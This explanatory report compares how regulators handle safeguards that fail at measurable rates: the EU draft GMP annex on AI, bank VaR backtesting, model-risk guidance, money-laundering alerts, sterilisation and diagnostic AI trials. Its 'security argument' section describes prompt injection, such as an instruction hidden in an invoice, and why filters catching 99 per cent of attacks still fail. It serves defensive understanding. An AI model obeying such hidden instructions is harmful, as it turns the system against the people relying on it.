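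One might think that B's variability at least makes its miss rate harder to measure, but generally it doesn't. Suppose a tester picks *n* cracked vials at random and shows each to the model once. With A, each vial has a 5 per cent chance of being one that A always misses. With B, each has a 1 per cent chance of being missed, averaged over vials and over runs. As long as one run does not affect another, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution in both cases:

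P(*k* misses) = C(*n*, *k*) × *m*^*k* × (1 − *m*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here *m* is the model's miss rate and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* vials from *n*. The same formula for the margin of error applies whether a miss comes from a fixed blind spot or from chance.

B does have a disadvantage when the manufacturer has to investigate a failure. If a cracked vial reaches a hospital, investigators can run the stored image through A again and reproduce the mistake, but B might give the right answer the second time. The manufacturer could make up for part of this by storing B's original answer with the image, and reproducing A's mistake does not explain why A made it.

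Even A could accept a vial on one pass and reject it on the next while meeting the draft's definition of deterministic. That definition requires the same answer only for identical inputs, and two photographs of the same vial are never quite identical, because the vial turns slightly or the light changes.

A repeatable model can also be wrong about a whole class of cases it has never seen. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company used an AI tool to classify manufacturing incidents by risk, and its quality team approved each classification. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. When a report lacked familiar words such as "sterile", the tool rated the incident low or medium, even though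 some of these incidents should have been rated high. Each rating looked plausible by itself, and Bhandari's review found the pattern only by comparing several months of results by site.

Running the packaging site's reports through the tool again would not have exposed this, because the tool would have underrated the same incidents again. Other parts of the draft might have exposed it. A test set with a subgroup for each site would probably have shown the problem before the tool went live there, and change control would have required the company to consider a new test before extending the tool to a new site. The company later tightened its change control and now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

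An auditor who has read the payment limit and tested a payment on each side of it has good reason to believe it will treat a payment of $73,412 correctly, because the same line of code handles every payment above $50,000. A learned model has no such line to read, so its correct answer on one cracked vial is only statistical evidence about the next, however reliably it repeats that answer. Much of the case for fixed rules therefore depends on people being able to read them, and the draft allows models that nobody can read in that sense.

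### How European regulators came to reconsider

The drafters' reasons for excluding language models also go beyond variability. McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, summarised a December 2025 talk by Ib Alstrup, a Danish medicines inspector who leads the drafting group. According to this summary, which no regulator vetted, the main problems are that language models confidently give false information and that their training pushes them to answer when they should admit uncertainty. Making a model fully repeatable would fix neither problem. The draft excludes language models because it requires fixed models and identical outputs, but Thinking Machines Lab has since shown that a language model can meet both conditions.

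Drapeau argues that the industry has never required a process to give identical results before validating it. Manufacturers routinely validate potency tests that use living cells, which vary by nature, and they manage variation between people through training, procedures and monitoring. Drapeau considers other problems with language models more serious. A manufacturer that did not assemble the training data cannot show that the data excluded its test cases. A model's explanation of its reasoning may be plausible without reflecting how it produced its answer, and the probability it assigns to its next word does not measure whether a statement is true. These seem better reasons for caution than variability, although they apply mainly to language models from outside suppliers and would not justify excluding every model whose output can vary.

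The inspectors' working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with PIC/S. The consultation closed in October 2025, and the EMA received about 1,300 public comments (EMA, 2026). At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked to be allowed to use language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they had no position yet. Paris (2026), reporting from an April conference in *European GMP Regulations*, wrote that a main theme of the comments was that the guidance should not ban specific technologies outright.

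Alstrup described three options in the December talk. Regulators could keep the ban, allow language models if a person checks the output, or allow them with technical guardrails that block or contain bad outputs. Alstrup doubted that people can check large volumes of AI output well, since research suggests that they become less vigilant when the output is usually right. The draft already treats human checking as fallible. If a manufacturer tests a model less because an operator makes the final decision, it should monitor the operator's consistency as in any other manual process, and may need to have every output reviewed.

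By May 2026 the regulators were openly considering a different criterion. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, said in Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafting group had to decide whether to stop asking if a model is deterministic or probabilistic and instead consider its impact on product quality and patient safety, and how the manufacturer can reduce the risks. According to McGhee, the group was also thinking of replacing the word "critical" with a description of cases where the impact is high and errors are hard to detect.

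EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026. On the event's web page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked what type and level of evidence, such as validation data, stress tests and failure analyses, would justify treating guardrails as a reliable safeguard. It also asked how guardrails can stay effective when the underlying model changes, and what risks arise when a supplier controls them. These questions make sense only if the agency thinks some evidence might be good enough.

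In another question, EMA asked whether there are "classes of critical decisions where no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient", and whether the effort needed to make generative AI safe might sometimes be so disproportionate that manufacturers should not use it. A ban on these grounds would depend on the decision and what an error could do. It might stop a manufacturer from using even a very accurate model for a decision such as the final release of a batch, whether or not the model's output was repeatable.

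The experts who led the discussion had an interest in the answer. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists representatives of industry and professional associations as the presenters for all six topics, including the limits of what manufacturers can make safe. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, so it may have heard dissent. EMA said the workshop would produce a report, but according to Drapeau, it had not yet appeared in mid-August.

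The final text of the annex is also pending. The inspectors plan to send it to the European Commission by the end of 2026, according to ECA Academy's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. On 4 November the annex was still a consultation draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The July 2025 ban is the regulators' only published position, and they have publicly questioned the distinction it is based on.

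### The security argument

Unlike a cracked vial in front of a camera, a fraudster who hides an instruction in an invoice is trying to get past the check. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and it has led some of them to a version of the second view that does not depend on repeatability.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out the argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. The NCSC argues that current language models have no equivalent separation, because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of tokens. Training can make a model less likely to follow a hidden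 instruction, but the NCSC warns that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

The NCSC advises organisations to assume that a language model can be fooled and to use deterministic safeguards to limit what it can then do. For example, when a model reads an email from outside the organisation, the surrounding software could withdraw the model's access to sensitive tools. The NCSC also recommends measures that make attacks harder, and monitoring to catch those that succeed. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the NCSC suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

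Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, argues that a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks earns a failing grade in security, because attackers keep trying until they find one that the filter misses. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95 per cent chance in 300. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

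Making the filter repeatable would make it useless for an attacker to resend a blocked message in the hope of a different result, but a message that got through once would keep getting through until someone changed the filter. Willison and the NCSC are asking for a limit that holds whatever the attacker writes, which a repeatable learned filter does not provide.

This argument is stronger than the one in the draft annex, but it applies to fewer cases. It works best where someone is attacking the system, a single successful attack would do serious damage, and a fixed rule can block that damage without blocking legitimate work. One example is a permission setting that stops an AI agent from changing bank details. No one can write a comparable rule against misleading summaries, because the agent has to be able to write summaries and no simple test identifies the misleading ones.

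Fixed rules also depend on people to apply them. Programmers have known how to prevent SQL injection for more than two decades, but attacks still succeed because someone forgets to use the safe method on one form. The method works every time it is used, but an auditor checking whether a company's websites are secure still has to find out how often its programmers use it.

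## The view that a measured failure rate is enough: financial regulators

Bank supervisors have counted the failures of one statistical safeguard since the 1990s. Every day, a large bank estimates how much its traders could lose over the next day, and both the bank and its supervisor expect the loss to exceed the estimate about one day in a hundred. The supervisor lets the bank use its own models to calculate part of its capital requirement. In return, the bank must count the days when its estimate was too low, and hold more capital if there are too many.

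### Backtesting a bank's loss estimates

Bankers call the estimate value-at-risk (VaR). If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99 per cent level is $10 million, its model implies that it will lose more than $10 million on only 1 per cent of trading days. VaR works as a safeguard by helping show how much capital the bank needs to absorb losses, though it does not prevent them. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

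Backtesting means comparing past estimates with what happened. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets standards for it that national authorities write into their own rules. The Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to compare each day's VaR with both its actual profit or loss, excluding fees and commissions, and the hypothetical profit or loss it would have made if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. The hypothetical result is useful because a trader who sells quickly on a bad morning can hide an error in the model.

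A day counts as an exception if the loss exceeds VaR. The bank counts exceptions separately for each of the two results and uses the higher total. A day also counts as an exception if the bank cannot calculate VaR or one of the results, so missing data cannot lower the count.

Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average (250 × 0.01). The Basel Committee sorts the actual count into three zones: green for zero to four exceptions, amber (formerly yellow) for five to nine, and red for ten or more. The count sets a multiplier, which the bank applies to its average modelled capital requirement over the previous 60 days. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 at five exceptions, 1.92 at nine and 2.00 in the red zone. For a bank with an average modelled requirement of $400 million, the fifth exception would raise the result from $600 million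 to $680 million, and the tenth to $800 million. In the red zone, the supervisor may also stop the bank from using the model.

The increases are meant to offset the model's apparent error. Five exceptions in 250 days is 2 per cent, so a VaR that should cover 99 per cent of days seems to cover only 98. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 99 per cent loss is about 2.33 standard deviations from the average and the 98 per cent loss about 2.05. The first is 1.13 times the second, and multiplying 1.50 by 1.13 gives about 1.70. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* notes that extreme losses may be more common than a normal distribution implies, and that this concern also influenced the multipliers.

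Individual trading desks face a simpler limit. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 per cent level, or more than 30 at the 97.5 per cent level, must use the regulators' standard formula instead of its own model. The desk must also show that its model captures what drives its profits and losses. If the rank correlation between the model's daily results and the desk's hypothetical results is below 0.7, the desk cannot use its model, even with no exceptions. Without this check, a desk could pass because markets had been quiet or because its VaR was far too high.

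US rules have a similar mechanism. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required banks to count their exceptions every quarter and use the multiplier that matched the count. In March 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and other federal agencies proposed new capital rules for the largest banks and those with significant trading activity. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) list no final version as of 2 December.

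### How much 250 days can show

Luck affects how many exceptions a bank has in a year, whether its model is accurate or poor. If exceptions on different days are independent, their number follows the same binomial formula as the missed vials, with 250 days and, for an accurate model, a 1 per cent chance of an exception on each day. This gives an 8.1 per cent chance of no exceptions, 20.5 per cent of one, 25.7 per cent of two, 21.5 per cent of three and 13.4 per cent of four. These add up to 89.2 per cent, so an accurate model will leave the green zone in about 11 per cent of years.

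Suppose instead that losses exceed VaR on 2 per cent of days, twice as often as they should. The formula then gives a 43.9 per cent chance of four exceptions or fewer. The bank would then stay in the green zone almost half the time. The Basel Committee published these probabilities for several levels of accuracy, and the chance of landing in each zone follows from them:

| True exception rate | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
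|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test is good at catching a model that fails five times as often as it should, but poor at catching one that fails twice as often. Moving the boundary would not fix this. If supervisors rejected every model with seven or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject only 1.4 per cent of accurate models, but they would accept a model with a 3 per cent exception rate 37.5 per cent of the time. The Committee therefore decided against a single pass mark. In the amber zone, where either a good or a bad model could have produced the count, it wants supervisors to encourage the bank to provide more information before they act. The bank must in any case document and explain every exception.

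Repeating the test catches more inaccurate models but also raises more false alarms. A model with a 2 per cent exception rate has only about an 8 per cent chance of staying in the green zone in three separate years (0.439^3), but an accurate model has a 29 per cent chance of leaving it at least once in that time. Supervisors can accept these false alarms because the penalty starts small. A bank that has five exceptions through bad luck has to use a multiplier about 13 per cent higher for a while, but it keeps its model.

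### What the 2008 crisis showed

In 2007 and 2008, many large banks had far more exceptions than their models implied, often several within a few weeks. The models generally relied on prices from the preceding few years, which had been calm, so they underestimated how far prices could fall and how many markets could fall together. Backtesting revealed the problem through rising exception counts, but only after the banks had lost the money, and the higher multipliers took effect when new capital was hardest to raise. A low count in a calm year was weak evidence of how a model would perform in a panic.

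The crisis also showed that the test doesn't measure how large the worst losses are. VaR is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on one day in 100, by any amount. Suppose two banks each have a VaR of $10 million and three exceptions in a year. One loses $11 million, $12 million and $13 million on those days, while the other loses $11 million, $12 million and $900 million. Both are in the green zone because the test only counts exceptions. Similarly, a filter's miss rate doesn't measure how much harm each miss causes.

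The Basel Committee changed the capital calculation in response. From 2009 it required banks to add a "stressed" VaR, based on a period of severe losses. Its current standard uses expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5 per cent of cases, which reflects how severe those losses are. The bank-wide backtest still uses VaR, however. Banks can easily check each day whether a loss exceeded a limit, but they need many extreme losses to test an estimate of the average extreme loss.

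### Why supervisors accept a safeguard that fails

Backtesting leaves little room for dispute. By the following evening the bank knows whether its loss exceeded VaR, so nobody has to judge whether the model failed. The Basel Committee set the tolerance in advance, so a bank with seven exceptions cannot decide afterwards that seven is normal for its business. The consequence also depends mainly on the count. Auditors applying AS 2201 can disagree about the same miss rate, but any supervisor who sees ten exceptions must raise the bank's multiplier or stop it using the model.

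Supervisors keep some discretion. In the amber zone, the number of exceptions "should generally inform" the increase in capital. A bank may also leave an exception out of the count if it came from a risk for which the bank already holds enough separate capital and the supervisor doesn't object.

Supervisors tolerate 2.5 exceptions a year partly because banks usually have the capital to absorb them. The capital requirement is a multiple of a modelled loss and covers more than one bad day, so a loss slightly above VaR costs the bank money without threatening it. The case for tolerating the same failure rate would be much weaker if each failure could be catastrophic.

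### The US guidance on model risk

Banks also use models to approve loans, detect fraud and value assets. For these, US regulators ask for similar evidence but largely let the bank decide how much error to tolerate and what happens when a model exceeds that limit. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their main guidance on such models, a 2011 document called SR 11-7, with a shorter one, SR 26-2.

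The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic rules and software not based on such theories. A system that estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent is therefore probably a model, while a coded payment limit is not. The US agencies assume that banks will use statistical models for important decisions and recommend extra checks on those models, whereas the draft EU rule on medicines excludes models with variable outputs from critical uses.

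The first of these checks is validation, in which a bank assesses how reliable a model is and where its limits are, generally before using it. This includes reviewing the model's design, data and assumptions. The agencies accept that a theoretical review may not be practical for every model, and suggest using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others instead. So a bank can use a model that is hard to interpret, as long as it has other evidence that the model is sound.

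The next check, outcomes analysis, compares the model's output with what actually happened. Suppose a bank decides that its fraud model should catch at least 90 per cent of fraudulent card payments. Customers report most card fraud within weeks, so the bank can soon calculate the share the model caught, although this omits any fraud that no customer noticed. If the share falls from 91 per cent in June to 84 per cent in September, the model no longer meets the bank's threshold, and the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding it. Ongoing monitoring looks for changes that could make old results misleading, such as new products, different customers or a shift in the market.

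The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", or critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. A model's developers may have chosen the test data, the performance threshold and the definition of success, so someone else needs to question those choices, even when the results are good. The amount of this work a bank does should depend on how much it relies on the model and for what purpose. A bank may not get the code or data for a model it buys from a vendor, but the agencies still consider it sound practice to understand the model's design and monitor its results.

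However, the agencies set no failure rates, and a bank that misses its own threshold faces no automatic penalty. They say the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and contains no enforceable standards. Failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors may still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of law or unsafe practices. The 2011 guidance advised banks to review each model at least once a year, but the new guidance lets the frequency vary. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, describes the old guidance as designed to fight the risk of using bad models and the new guidance as recognising the risk of not using models.

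### Generative AI and the missing request for information

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The principles still apply to other AI models, such as those trained to score fraud risk. A bank should use its general risk management to decide what controls it needs for anything the guidance excludes. The agencies therefore have not banned the use of a language model to review payments, but they have not said what evidence would justify relying on one.

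In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In written testimony in June, the head of the OCC (2026) was still planning to seek the public's views. In July a consultancy's review, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), also described the request as planned. The agencies appear not to have published it since, as neither the OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026), up to 4 December, nor its bulletins, up to 2 December, list it.

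On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners to use in reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", its new term for AI. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, whatever the technology. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. European medicines inspectors were considering a similar change of criterion in May.

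According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework also lets banks set metrics and thresholds based on a system's potential consequences, autonomy and expected variability. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events addresses the weakness that VaR showed in 2008, since a good average can hide a rare, severe failure. But Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements, and like the April guidance, it leaves each bank to choose its own thresholds.

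### The UK's broader approach

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, published principles on model risk in a 2023 supervisory statement, SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital. They largely overlap with the US guidance, including on validation, monitoring and independent review, but they apply to more systems and put more pressure on banks.

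The UK definition of a model allows qualitative outputs, so it could include a language model that sorts customers' complaints by seriousness. SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of their model controls to complex deterministic rules that materially affect business decisions, even if those rules are not models. A UK bank would therefore have reason to test a complicated set of lending rules for wrong decisions, even though the rules always give the same answer for the same inputs. Under the US guidance, those rules may not need such testing.

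The PRA expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. It does not prescribe an acceptable failure rate for models in general, so the bank chooses its own tolerance and has to defend it to the supervisor.

### Testing money-laundering alerts

Banks have to watch their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the authorities. They can't investigate every payment, so software selects some for review. Suppose a bank's software creates an alert whenever an account receives more than $20,000 in cash in a week. The rule is deterministic, but it misses some share of money launderers because they deposit less.

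To tune the rule, the bank first looks at the alerts it already produces. If investigators find suspicious activity in 400 out of 4,000 alerts, one alert in ten was useful. When hardly any of the alerts just above $20,000 are useful, the bank may consider raising the threshold to free up its investigators.

The alerts can't show what the rule missed, so the bank also tests below the threshold. It might identify the 3,000 accounts that received between $15,000 and $20,000 in a week, pick 300 at random, and have investigators review them as if the software had flagged them. If 3 of the 300 turn out to be suspicious, the bank can estimate that there are about 30 such cases among the 3,000 accounts. Of the roughly 430 suspicious cases above $15,000, the rule would then be missing about 7 per cent. Lowering the threshold to $15,000 would catch them but would require 3,000 more investigations,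 or 100 for each additional case. (How precise such an estimate is depends on the size of the sample.)

Since 2017, New York's financial regulator has required the banks it supervises to test their monitoring systems before and after introducing them and to keep reviewing whether the thresholds still make sense. Neither New York nor the federal agencies set a percentage of suspicious cases that a bank may miss. For sanctions screening, the law can be stricter about a single missed match.

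The 7 per cent is a much weaker measurement than a count of VaR exceptions. It leaves out accounts that received less than $15,000 and launderers who use methods that no rule covers. It also depends on investigators' opinions, since a bank seldom learns whether a customer it reported was a criminal. If the investigators don't recognise a new laundering method, they will pass the same accounts that the software does, and the estimated miss rate will be too low.

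It is also somewhat unclear whether the model guidance covers these systems. SR 26-2 replaced a 2021 statement on how the older guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems. A learned model that scores transactions for risk fits the new definition of a model, while a plain cash threshold probably doesn't. A threshold that the bank chose through statistical analysis may or may not fit, because the agencies exclude only rules with no statistical theory behind "their design or use".

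The largest penalty in the OCC's history shows what can happen when a known failure has no automatic consequence. In October 2026 the agency fined Bank of America $750 million, and the U.S. Treasury put the total penalties against the bank at more than $1.21 billion. According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), the OCC found that the bank's system had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. The bank had known for years that potentially suspicious activity was not reaching its investigators, and its audit function had missed long-standing problems that examiners later found. The OCC had ordered the bank to fix its programme in December 2024, but more than a year later the bank had completed few of the main steps. A bank whose VaR model failed for that long would have faced a higher capital multiplier within months, without anyone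 having to decide whether the failure deserved punishment.

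## The view that a measured failure rate is enough: medical regulators

Bank supervisors can count failures because even an accurate VaR model produces two or three a year. Medical regulators also accept safeguards that fail at a known rate, but the rates they tolerate vary widely. A device that screens for eye disease may miss one in eight patients who have it, while a steriliser should leave no more than about one vial in a million contaminated. Manufacturers can measure the screening device's miss rate directly, but they have to calculate the steriliser's contamination rate.

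### Sterility as a probability

The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, accepts a small probability that an injection is not sterile, even though live bacteria in an injection can kill a patient. An older edition of its chapter *1211 Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles* defines the sterility of a batch "in probabilistic terms", because nobody could show that every unit is sterile without destroying them all. For injections sterilised by steam in their final containers, the accepted target is a chance of less than one in a million that a living microorganism remains.

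Testing the finished product cannot show that a manufacturer has met this target. In the usual test, a laboratory takes up to 20 units from a batch and checks whether anything grows. If 1 per cent of the batch is contaminated, a sample of 20 has about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^20) of including a contaminated unit. Nelson Labs, a testing company, puts the chance at 2 per cent when one unit in 1,000 is contaminated. Larger samples are expensive because the test destroys every unit in them. According to BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing*, even testing the whole batch would not prove that it was sterile, since some microorganisms might not grow under the test conditions.

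Manufacturers instead measure how quickly the process kills. They expose heat-resistant bacterial spores to steam and work out the D value, which is the number of minutes at a given temperature that kills 90 per cent of them. Each further D value of time cuts the number of survivors by another factor of ten:

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

Here N₀ is the average number of microorganisms in a vial at the start, t is the time in minutes and N is the average number left. The USP gives an example of spores with a D value of 1.5 minutes at about 121 °C. Suppose each vial starts with 100 microorganisms that are as resistant as those spores:

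| Minutes of steam | Average survivors per vial | Chance that a 20-vial test finds contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | almost 100% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 18% |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 0.000001 | 0.002% |

After 12 minutes, or eight D values, about one vial in a million contains a survivor. No practical test could confirm this rate, so the manufacturer relies on a causal model in which heat destroys proteins the microorganism needs and kills the same proportion of survivors each minute. Engineers can check the model at short exposures, when there are still survivors to count, and then extrapolate far beyond their data.

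An air pocket that kept the steam away from a few vials would make the calculation badly wrong, and a 20-vial test would probably not reveal the error. Under a later edition of the USP chapter, manufacturers therefore put temperature sensors and spores inside a fully loaded steriliser. If the product can stand the heat, they often run the process for much longer than the calculation requires, a practice the industry calls overkill. If it can't, they need a good estimate of N₀, based on many earlier batches.

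The extrapolation is easier to see in a method that manufacturers can use for gamma radiation. They look for a dose that leaves about one sample in 100 non-sterile, then calculate the full dose from the resistance of the microorganisms that survive. The failure rate they observe is 10,000 times higher than the one they are aiming for. A periodic audit checks that the findings still hold.

This approach also makes a deviation easy to define. The measured kill rate is evidence that the process is well designed, and the steriliser's temperature log is evidence that it worked for a particular batch. Giving a batch 11 minutes of steam instead of 12 is a deviation, even though only about five vials in a million would be contaminated. The one vial in a million that is still contaminated after the full 12 minutes does not count as a deviation.

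### Inspecting vials by eye

Human inspection has no equivalent of the D value used in sterilization. Manufacturers of injectable drugs have long had people check every vial for cracks and particles, and they know that inspectors miss some. A particle may be visible only when it drifts past at the right angle, so the same person can accept a vial on one inspection and reject it on the next.

To measure how often this happens, manufacturers use the Knapp method, which Julius Knapp and a colleague published around 1980. The manufacturer mixes vials with known defects and good vials into a test set, which several inspectors examine repeatedly without knowing which vials are which. If five inspectors examine each vial ten times and reject a particular vial 45 of the 50 times, its detection probability is 90 per cent. Vials rejected at least 70 per cent of the time are in the "reject zone", those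 rejected less than 30 per cent of the time are in the "accept zone", and the rest are in a grey zone.

An inspection machine qualifies if it rejects vials in the reject zone at least as often as human inspectors do. Suppose the inspectors reject these vials 88 per cent of the time on average, and the machine 92 per cent. The machine passes, although it misses 8 per cent of vials with fairly obvious defects and may do worse than people on some of them. The manufacturer also has to check that the machine doesn't reject too many good vials.

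The draft EU annex applies the same principle by requiring an AI model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Ulrich Köllisch, a data integrity consultant, says in Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* that manufacturers already use statistical methods to validate visual inspection, and that similar principles can apply to AI systems whose output varies.

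The Knapp method measures performance only on the defects included in the test set. A new supplier's glass might crack in a way that neither the inspectors nor the machine has encountered. Inspectors may also look harder during a test than on an ordinary shift. Manufacturers partly make up for these limits by re-examining a random sample of the vials that passed inspection, which gives some evidence of what defects get through in normal production.

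### Preset targets for diagnostic AI

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the images. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. In the trial supporting the decision, staff at ten primary-care sites photographed the eyes of 900 people with diabetes, and a specialist reading centre independently judged who had the disease.

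The developers had set two targets in advance. Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the system detects, should exceed 85 per cent, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, should exceed 82.5 per cent. Among the 819 patients whose results they could analyse, sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and specificity was 90.7 per cent. The system therefore missed 12.8 per cent of diseased patients, which is its failure rate per demand. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could have been somewhat below the target.

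The balance between the two kinds of error can vary widely between devices. DermaSensor helps primary-care doctors decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious skin lesion. According to Practical Dermatology's *The State of AI in Dermatology*, it had a sensitivity of 96.5 per cent and a specificity of only 20.7 per cent in its validation study, so it would flag about 79 of every 100 harmless lesions. That rate would be unacceptable in a test for the general population, but the study covered only lesions that a doctor already wanted to biopsy. A false alarm may change little for those patients, while a missed melanoma could be fatal.

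Both studies measured accuracy against a reference diagnosis. A large Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening went further and compared AI-supported care with existing care. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its final results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial had 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

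AI-supported screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent for standard screening, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups (epocrates, a medical reference service). The researchers could estimate what each method missed by counting interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The trial met its main goal of showing that the AI group's rate was not worse by more than a preset margin.

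A position paper by an expert panel, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, gives the detection rates as 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. These figures explain where the gain in sensitivity came from:

With AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Without AI: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = about 74%

If the interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, the first figure would still have been about 78 per cent. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from fewer appearing later. The 12 per cent fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. Screening can also find cancers that would never have harmed the patient. The panel thinks this is not the main explanation for the extra cancers found, because most of them were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

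The evidence is still stronger than most companies will have for a financial control. The researchers measured the failure rates of the old and new methods on comparable women over the same period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the researchers' interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which gave no sign that detection had declined. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent in the trial, so the new method would have been useful even if its failure rate had only been no worse than the old one's.

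The trial tested the AI and the radiologists together, so its results do not show how the software would perform alone. An auditor could make the same point about an AI agent in accounts payable, since a failure rate measured while a manager checks the agent's work is weak evidence of the rate without those checks.

### Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable

Neither 87.2 per cent nor 80.5 per cent is acceptable in itself. Medical device manufacturers usually use ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, to judge whether a figure is acceptable. The standard defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity.

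The manufacturer first sets criteria for acceptable risk, then lists the ways the device could hurt someone and estimates the risk of each. It reduces the risks by changing the design if possible, then by adding protective measures, and only then by warning users. The risk that remains is called residual risk. A device with a residual risk that doesn't meet the criteria may still be acceptable if the manufacturer can't practicably reduce the risk further and the medical benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer also judges the residual risks together, and has to revisit its conclusions as reports come in from hospitals and patients.

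Suppose a retinal screening system examines 10,000 people a year. Of these, 2,000 have the disease, and the system misses 13 per cent of them, or 260 people. If 5 per cent of those 260 lose some vision before their next examination, the misses contribute to 13 cases of harm a year. The manufacturer could reduce that number by recommending more frequent screening. It could also argue that many of the 2,000 would otherwise have gone unscreened, so the system prevents far more harm than it causes.

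ISO 14971 sets no maximum for the 13 cases, just as AS 2201 sets no maximum miss rate. However, it requires the manufacturer to set its criteria before it has the results, and a regulator can reject those criteria. Its method also depends on a reasonable estimate of probability. IEC 62304, a companion standard for medical software, doesn't need that estimate to classify how dangerous a program could be, because the classification assumes that the software will fail.

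In the United States, the FDA reviews many devices before they go on sale. For the riskiest ones, the law requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, nearly the same phrase accountants use for internal control. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommended that manufacturers describe the data behind the model, keep test data separate from training data, and report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant groups of patients. It also recommended that they test how well users perform with the device and plan how to monitor it after launch. The FDA set no general pass mark because the acceptable error depends on what the device is for. Separate guidance lets manufacturers get certain changes approved in advance.

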